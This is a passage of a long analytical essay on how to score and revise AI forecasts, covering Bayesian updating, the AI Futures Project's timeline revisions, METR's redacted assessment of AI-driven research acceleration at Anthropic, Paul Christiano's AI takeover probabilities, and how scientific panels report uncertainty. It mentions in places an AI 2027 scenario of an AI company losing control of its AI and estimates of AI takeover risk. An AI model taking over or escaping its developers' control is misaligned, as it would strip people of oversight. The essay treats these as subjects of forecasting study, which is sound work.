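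Even these readers forecast only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that with a correct one they would still have forecast no more than about $19 billion. They also put only a 30 percent chance on OpenAI raising its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

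### Predictions that came too early

People have also predicted far more progress than occurred. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Early in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months.

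AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions about AI, lists all four forecasts as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 came true.

The site picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often optimists are right. The site also has to turn loose remarks into yes-or-no questions. Altman had said "may", and his claim about AI agents joining the workforce is hard to grade because many programmers already used such agents in 2025. Musk's prediction is easier to grade, since AI at the end of 2025 still failed at many things that ordinary people can do.

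Todd suggests a simple correction to AI company leaders' predictions. If they expect something within six months, it will probably take six to 18 months. This rule would explain why a prediction can fail and still be more informative than a sceptic's. But it is based on about a year and a half of short-range claims, and nobody has shown that it works over longer periods. If it did, Hassabis's prediction of AGI in two to three years would become two to nine years.

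Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider economy have been too early more often than forecasts of its abilities. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in output or employment by now, and he agrees that there has been none. The AI Digest readers, who forecast benchmarks so well, expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI early, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. AI companies' revenue is an exception, having grown faster than almost anyone expected. But an AI company can multiply its sales several times over and still account for very little of a national economy.

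### Surprises are easier to remember

When AI won Olympiad gold, people looked up the forecasters who had given it a 2 percent chance, but hardly anyone looks up a 2 percent forecast when the event doesn't happen. A list of well-known surprises will therefore make forecasters look too cautious even if they were perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 5 percent chance, a bold forecaster gives each a 25 percent chance, and one event happens. That event favours the bold forecaster by 5 to 1. But each of the 19 events that didn't happen favours the cautious forecaster by 0.95 to 0.75, which multiplies to about 89 to 1. Together, the 20 outcomes favour the cautious forecaster by about 18 to 1, so counting only the event that happened would reverse the result.

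Avoiding this mistake requires scoring every question on a list fixed in advance. Levermore did so and found no general bias in either direction. In *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, Metaculus staff did something similar with all 64 of the platform's resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions with numerical answers, and they report that the community's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. They were responding to an analysis that used only a small part of the list and gave the community a Brier score of 0.237 on the yes-or-no questions, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying "50 percent".

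Selection after the fact can't explain the XPT results, because the organisers chose the four AI tests in 2022 and AI beat the forecasts on all of them. Steinhardt also chose his tests in advance, and AI beat the first year's forecasts on three of the four. But the choice of questions may also have favoured AI. Forecasting questions need clear answers, so they tend to be about tests that a computer or an examiner can mark, and AI companies find it easiest to train their systems on those tasks. If organisers had asked as many questions about household robots or office productivity as about mathematics and programming, forecasters might have had a more mixed record.

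Other small probabilities will come due soon. In LEAP, the median expert, superforecaster and member of the public each gave a 5 percent chance that by the end of 2027 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. If that happens, people will cite it for years as proof that forecasters underestimated AI. The forecasters should get a little credit if it doesn't happen, but they probably won't get any.

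### How much a benchmark surprise should change a forecast

The XPT's ratio of about 3 to 1 compares two groups of forecasters. Someone updating their probability of transformative AI by 2036 needs a different ratio, the probability of the surprise if transformative AI arrives by then divided by its probability if it doesn't.

Two people can reasonably draw very different conclusions from an AI system's early Olympiad gold. Suppose both start with a 5 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. One thinks that a system able to win Olympiad gold will soon be useful across science and engineering, and that such an early win was three times as likely if transformative AI is close as if it is not. She should raise her probability to about 14 percent. The other remembers that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 with little effect on the economy. He thinks the early win was only 1.2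 times as likely if transformative AI is close, so he should raise his probability to about 6 percent. If they later learn the MATH and MMLU results, neither should update by the full amount again, because those results largely have the same cause as the Olympiad win.

The scored forecasts do little to help choose between these two people. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI adds that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. The researcher Ege Erdil expects AGI decades from now, partly because he thinks benchmark scores are a poor measure of how close it is. High scores in 2025 therefore don't count against his forecast the way they would if he had expected low scores.

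RE-Bench shows why his view is reasonable. In 2025 AI overtook the human experts' score on it, but the benchmark consists of seven tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Robotics also has a weaker record, so results in mathematics should have less effect on an estimate like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, which depends on cheap, capable robots.

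How much someone who gave transformative AI less than 1 percent should update depends on why her number was so low. If she thought AI would need decades to produce original mathematics, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture refuted that reason, and she now needs either a new reason or a higher probability. If she thought companies and governments would take decades to reorganise around even very capable machines, she has no reason to change her forecast much, and figures on output and employment would be better evidence for her than another medal.

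## When is a forecast revised, credited or given up?

A forecast with a fixed deadline should change every year, even if nothing happens. Karnofsky's 10 percent chance of transformative AI between 2016 and 2036 is about 0.5 percent a year if spread evenly. After ten years without transformative AI or other relevant news, the chance for the second ten would be 1 − √0.9, or about 5.1 percent, roughly half the original figure.

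Someone who expected progress to come late should lower her forecast less. If she had put 2 percent on the first decade and 8 percent on the second, and the first decade passed without transformative AI, her forecast would now be 8/98, or 8.2 percent.

News can move the probability much further. Raising it from 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, to 50 percent takes evidence that is nine times as likely if transformative AI is coming by the deadline as if it isn't. Starting from the 5.1 percent left after ten quiet years, it takes evidence about 18 times as likely. A sceptic who started at 1 percent in 2016 would have about 0.5 percent left and would need evidence about 200 times as likely. Anyone who gave one of these starting probabilities in 2016 and now thinks transformative AI by 2036 is more likely than not is implicitly claiming to have seen evidence that strong.

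### Revisions should not be predictable

A forecaster who expects her probability to be higher next month should raise it today. If she is consistent, her expected revision is zero, because the possible rises and falls, weighted by their chances, cancel out.

A forecaster should expect a long series of small cuts to her forecast, which shouldn't be held against her. If she gives a 10 percent chance spread evenly over 20 years, there is a 99.5 percent chance that the first year will pass without the event and lower her forecast by about half a point, and a 0.5 percent chance that the event will happen and raise it by 90 points. Her median date can also move for harmless reasons. If the yearly chance never changes, the median stays the same number of years ahead, so it moves one year later with each year that passes without the event.

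A run of revisions towards earlier dates is more suspicious, because the passing of time can't produce it. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction one time in four, and six in a row one time in 32. A long run suggests that the forecaster adjusts too little to new evidence each time. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in three successive surveys, though each survey had different respondents.

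Forecasters can also overreact and then have to reverse themselves. If a forecaster starts at probability p and keeps updating until the question resolves, the squares of her changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). For a starting probability of 10 percent, that is 0.09. A forecaster who goes from 10 to 50 percent, back to 10 and up to 50 again has already reached 0.48, over five times the average. That could still happen by chance on a single question, so the test is reliable only across many questions.

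### How far the LEAP panel moved

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the LEAP panel estimated how likely AI was to end up at each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, along with those of the public:

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
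|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. That is a noticeable change for nine months, but participants disagreed a lot. Fifteen percent raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level, and the rest changed theirs by one level or less.

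The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did and ended up almost exactly where the experts had been the previous summer. If they keep arriving at the experts' old forecasts, that will suggest they are updating too slowly. A single revision can't show that, and the news from those nine months may have surprised the superforecasters more than the experts.

### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

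The AI Futures Project has the best-documented series of revisions. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and loses control of the resulting AI. The year in the title was roughly the one they considered most likely, but their median dates were later.

Since then they have mostly forecast when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November 2026 they switched to a harder milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their median dates were:

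| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row understates the change because its milestone is harder. In August, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been around the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030.

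*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the change in April. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and the newest models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, instead of three, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate, the easier requirement brings the forecast forward by about 1.6 doublings, or six months.

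Some of these reasons are better than others. METR's measurements were already the forecast's main indicator, so a faster trend had to bring its dates forward. Kokotajlo changed the requirement after seeing a model he found impressive, and outsiders can't check whether a less impressive one would have led him to raise it.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the method forecast an Automated Coder in May 2028.

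The current speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey gave an average of 4x. With the other inputs unchanged, 1.2x would put the Automated Coder in spring 2029 and 4x in autumn 2027. The doubling time matters even more. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, the date would be early 2030. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that their three methods produced similar dates for Kokotajlo, but the same person chose the inputs for all three.

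The authors also compare real events with their scenario, *AI 2027*. In April they judged that AI was progressing about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, so something that takes 24 months there would take about 37 in reality. By August their estimate was 70 to 90 percent, or 27 to 34 months. In November they wrote that the world was five months ahead of the scenario, but this referred only to how much AI was speeding up AI research. That figure came from an estimate for one company, so it shouldn't replace the earlier estimate for the whole scenario.

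### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval excludes 1, so the faster rise is unlikely to be noise. But the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives this as one reason the index may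 exaggerate the acceleration. Another reason is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen again recently.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. If AI accounted for 80 percent of the 0.9 gain above normal speed, AI alone would give 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times normal speed. The same calculation for METR's wider range gives about 1.2 to 2.6 times normal speed.

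Even 1.7 is a large number, because it describes the whole company's progress. If AI helps every researcher work 1.7 times as fast, progress will normally speed up by less than that, since researchers still share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

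Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public version contains METR's conclusions, the index results and a list of what it couldn't discuss. METR acknowledges that readers must trust its judgment more than they should have to, and adds that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

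Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other companies go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Whatever the motive, outsiders should give METR's estimate less weight than they would if they could examine the data.

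### From a speed-up to a date

METR's report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For both forecasts, they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, gave a date of July or September 2027. Other simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027, but it was later when the futures also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Much of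 the data behind these methods comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent studies would be.

Three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Another problem with the filtered model, then, is that its February date comes from unusual results of a model that had just made a bad prediction. The authors considered several explanations, including wrong inputs and a wrong structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

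Filtering also treats METR's estimate as exact. If someone fully trusted the model's 4 percent, and thought METR's report was five times as likely if the speed-up was that large as if it wasn't, she should raise her probability only to 17 percent. She would have to think the report was 24 times as likely to reach even odds. That is hard to justify from the report alone, because METR's range extends down to 1.3 times for all causes together.

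Kokotajlo and his colleagues had good reason not to trust the model's 4 percent, since any model of this subject may be wrong. They also had other evidence, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was led by AI. But if they set the 4 percent aside because they distrusted the model, most of their revision comes from losing confidence in it, and its replacement is likely to change too. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their calculations might contain errors.

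### Paul Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano is more cautious than most people who expect AI soon. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Patel called these timelines relatively modest in his introduction.

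In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If the two interviews were about similar events, his probability for 2030 must have risen from 15 to at least 33 percent. An increase that large requires evidence at least 2.8 times as likely if such AI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. The revision is large but not excessive after several years of rapid progress.

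He gave his reasons in three public lectures in Toronto that month, arguing that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than had been made in the previous decade. He said the same could happen in machine learning, which resembles mathematics but is messier and needs more computing power. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "material risk" within six to 18 months. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that he also thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

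Only the one-in-three forecast is nearly specific enough to score, because it gives a probability, a deadline and a description of the event. "High" and "material" could mean almost any probability, and the coin-flip forecast has no date. Even the one-in-three forecast is awkward to score, because if nobody slows down and no AI tries to overthrow a government, people may disagree about whether one could have succeeded.

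The AI Futures Project's milestones have the same weakness. They depend on what a company would prefer, and no company is likely to announce that it would rather fire all its researchers than give up AI. Christiano and the AI Futures authors all want companies to slow down. If some companies do so a little, forecasters may also disagree at the end of 2027 about whether the slowdown condition still held.

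### Overdue, excessive or badly supported?

Mowshowitz thinks that many of the November revisions were late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Opus 5.5. Yet METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly and told people who made large revisions that they had probably been wrong before.

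He is partly right, because anyone who believed the companies' claims should have revised earlier. But the companies had obvious reasons to exaggerate, so someone who discounted their claims could reasonably wait for an independent group to confirm them. The public evidence was also less clear. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first of these models appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so this earlier acceleration can't explain all of METR's result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, without a lasting change in speed.

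In the spring, Benjamin Todd thought it was too early to answer the question in his title, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in computing power might explain it. METR has since examined that explanation, and its confidence that computing power was not the cause is a good reason for Todd to revise his view, even though he can't see all the evidence for it.

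Mowshowitz also thinks some people revised too much. In his response to the new forecasts, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. His numbers are close to those of Lifland and colleagues. Evidence only about 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other is enough to move a forecast from 45 to 55 percent, so two people could differ this much because they trust METR's hidden evidence to different degrees.

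Markus Brinsa's more basic complaint in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) is that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence. He points out that Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

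This episode weakens trust in Anthropic's public figures, because people who relied on the published wording would have thought the speed-up was smaller than the company privately considered plausible. It also supports the direction of the November revisions, but it doesn't show that the new dates are right. A company could improve its test scores twice as fast for a year and then run short of good ideas or computing power. METR saw no sign of such a limit within the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding changed several times during the investigation.

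### How much a quiet 2027 should cost

If 2027 ends without superintelligence, some people will say the forecasters have been discredited. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz argues that the forecasters should lose only about as much credibility as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a substantial chance when others gave Clinton a 99 percent chance of winning.

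The comparison with Silver is fair to Christiano, because the likelihood ratios are similar. Silver's final forecast gave Clinton about a 71 percent chance, so her victory would have favoured the people who said 99 percent by about 1.4 to 1. If a year passes without a slowdown and without the superintelligence Christiano described, that will favour a sceptic who gave the superintelligence a 1 percent chance by 0.99 to 0.67, or about 1.5 to 1. Someone who had trusted Christiano and the sceptic equally should then be about 60 percent sure that the sceptic's number was better.

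It is too generous to anyone who gave 2027 more than an even chance. For example, a forecaster at 60 percent would lose to the same sceptic by about 2.5 to 1 if no Superhuman AI Researcher arrived that year, and would win by 60 to 1 if one did. Lifland and colleagues called its arrival in 2027 likely, so a year without one should count against them more than against Christiano, though it wouldn't refute them.

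A missed date is even weaker evidence against a forecast if it was only the most likely year. A forecaster who spreads her probability over 30 years can give even the most likely one no more than 10 percent, which leaves at least a 90 percent chance that the event won't happen that year. The events of *AI 2027* could therefore come late without showing that the probabilities behind it were wrong.

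But a distribution must be able to fail at some point. The authors' August forecasts for an Automated Coder show where that point lies for each of them:

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's August forecast gave only a 10 percent chance that no Automated Coder would exist in April 2030. If none exists by then, a rival who gave that outcome 90 percent will be ahead by 9 to 1, and Kokotajlo's forecast would be hard to defend. By the same standard, Lifland's forecast would remain defensible until 2070. His wider range was sensible given what he knew, but he should also get less credit than Kokotajlo if the Automated Coder arrives in 2027. All three forecasts assumed that companies would go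 as fast as was technically feasible.

### Right for the wrong reason

Scoring rules use only the forecast probability and the outcome. Someone deciding which forecasters to trust next also needs to know why a forecast succeeded, because good reasoning is more likely than luck to produce another success.

If an Automated Coder arrives in November 2027, the median in Kokotajlo's August forecast will have been exactly right. But the model behind it assigned a probability of less than 4 percent to the speed-up that METR appears to have found a year earlier. If that speed-up is the main cause, he will deserve full credit for the date but much less for the model.

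Sceptics can be lucky in the same way. A sceptic might give transformative AI a 1 percent chance of arriving in 2027 because she thinks AI can never do original research. If governments halt AI development early that year, she will be right about 2027, but that won't support her reason, which the disproof of the unit distance conjecture had already weakened.

### Naming the indicator first

People can nearly always find a reason for a belief after forming it. If a forecaster watches five independent indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent. By reporting only that indicator, she can make a coincidence look like evidence. She can't do this if she has to choose the indicator in advance.

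The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might cross the threshold imminently.

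The company set the threshold before METR published its estimate, so nobody can accuse METR of choosing a factor of two because it looked alarming. That makes the result more persuasive than Kokotajlo's decision to lower his requirement after seeing Opus 4.6. But setting a threshold doesn't settle who decides whether a company has reached it. METR's estimate ranges from well below two to well above it, and Anthropic controls most of the data. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from them were low.

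The November forecasts can be tested in a similar way long before 2030. In their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume that progress continues at least as fast as in the year to October 2026, and most of the calculations leave out any further speed-up from automation. If Anthropic's models improve at only the old rate in the first half of 2027, they should move their dates later without waiting for the year to end. If progress speeds up again, sceptics who expected a shortage of ideas or computing power to slow it should raise their probabilities just as promptly.

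## How do scientific bodies treat a forecast that many of their members doubt?

The forecasts revised in November 2026 came from individuals and small groups, who can change a number quickly. A scientific panel needs a text that all its members can sign, even when they doubt one another's forecasts, so panels on advanced AI have mostly given no number.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs and Andrew Ng, whose doubts about evil AI Karnofsky later cited. After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed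 the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

One of the three subgroups of an AAAI panel considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report "overall skepticism" about this and about a large-scale loss of control of AI systems, but give no probability. The subgroup nevertheless suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

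The chairs' text explains very little about why the panel thought an "intelligence explosion" was improbable. The closest it comes to a reason is a remark that AI researchers themselves found their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists also wanted research to define the term better, and the chairs expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely such an event was. If the term still needed defining, the panel had a weak basis for telling the public that the event was improbable. Two members could also have signed a statement calling the probability "low" when one meant 10 percent and the other meant one in a million.

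The panel treated criminal uses of AI differently. It knew of no case in which anyone had used AI methods to build malicious software that learns about its victims, but it still recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". It also called for research on an intelligence explosion, which nobody had seen either, but it combined that call with reassurance. Its members could probably imagine the steps to smarter computer viruses much more easily than the steps to such an explosion.

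In *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, Horvitz and Selman (2012) record disagreement only through phrases such as "some panelists", without names, vote counts or opposing arguments. They called the report interim because the panel had not yet issued its final one, and they kept that label when they republished it three years later, in 2012, in a book about the singularity.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalls that the panel's members had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He then describes a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Better perception is weak evidence that computers will soon design their own successors, but it was a good reason to reconsider any reassurance that relied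 on slow progress.

### Stanford's reports every five years

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study now known as AI100, which Stanford University hosts, to the AAAI panel. Every five years, a standing committee appoints a new panel to assess the state of AI.

Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-member panel of 2016, which found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel added that machines with long-term goals of their own were not likely to be developed in the near future, but it did not say how unlikely this was or how long it meant by the near future. Stone and four other members had also served on the AAAI panel, so the similar verdicts of 2009 and 2016 are weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be.

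In 2021 another panel of 17, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, discussed the prospects for more general AI without giving a date or a probability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the chair of the next panel revisited the 2021 expectations five years later in a public talk on why the field's insiders underestimated how far developers would get by scaling up the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

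The chair was Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, and the 2026 report came out on 10 November. The panel had 12 members, including Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn was another co-author (Winter, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*). None of the report's 12 main conclusions gives a probability for AGI or transformative AI, or describes a disagreement within the panel (reproduced in Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

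The tone has changed a great deal since 2009. The AAAI panel complained then that science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes, whereas the 2026 panel concludes that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". It doesn't specify these risks in that conclusion, so it could mean loss of control, cyberattacks or both. The 2026 panel also names cybersecurity as a major area of risk, which the AAAI panel had foreseen.

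The panel gives reasons to expect both faster and slower progress. Developers are running short of new high-quality data, and computing power for the largest models costs too much, so the panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. Constantin reports the panel's view that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects do not show up in national economic data or in companies' returns. But the panel says that few people predicted today's AI even five years ago, and that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising.

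This last statement is an odd sort of forecast. If the panel expects AI to go further than its members now think likely, they should raise their estimates. If the statement means only that something unforeseen will happen, it is reasonable but doesn't help anyone choose between 1 and 10 percent. The panel admits that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

### The International AI Safety Reports and the UN panel

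The International AI Safety Report has a wider membership and comes out more often. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The second edition followed in February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement among experts without combining their views into a single estimate. The 2025 edition said that expert opinion on losing control of AI within the next several years varied greatly. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity made it worth attention. The 2026 edition treats several paths to 2030 as plausible and doesn't assign probabilities to them. Progress could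 slow or level off, continue at about its recent rate, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

A reader therefore learns that serious people disagree, which the AAAI text barely showed, but not how many experts hold each view or what evidence would decide between them. The same sentence would be true whether 20 or 95 of 100 experts found loss of control implausible. AAAI's 2025 survey at least counted respondents.

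In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with a mandate to produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. That mandate closely follows the role of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has spent decades working out how a large group of scientists can report something uncertain.

### How the climate panel states uncertainty

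IPCC authors follow a shared guidance note, last rewritten in 2010, that separates the likelihood of an outcome from confidence in a finding, which is how far the evidence supports it. They rate confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well different lines of evidence agree.

For likelihood, authors choose from a list of phrases with fixed numerical meanings. The lower half of the list can be compared with two forecasts of transformative AI discussed earlier, Karnofsky's 10 percent and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4 percent:

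| Phrase | Probability | Covers 10%? | Covers 0.4%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Yes | Yes |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Only just | Yes |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | No | Yes |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | No | Yes |

The fixed meanings prevent an author from writing "unlikely" and later claiming to have meant 45 percent, but readers can still misinterpret the words. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports. The participants took the phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced this error.

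Under the guidance, authors should give a likelihood only when the evidence can support one. Otherwise, they describe the evidence and how consistent it is, or give only a level of confidence. A likelihood doesn't have to come from a model or a long record of past cases, and the guidance explicitly allows authors to use expert judgment.

The IPCC also discusses very damaging outcomes that are improbable or whose probability nobody can estimate well. Its 2021 report gives a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It rates a rise approaching 2 metres as low confidence but says this can't be ruled out, because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets break up. An engineer designing a sea wall can use the likely range for an ordinary road and the higher figure for a nuclear power station.

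### What would work for AI

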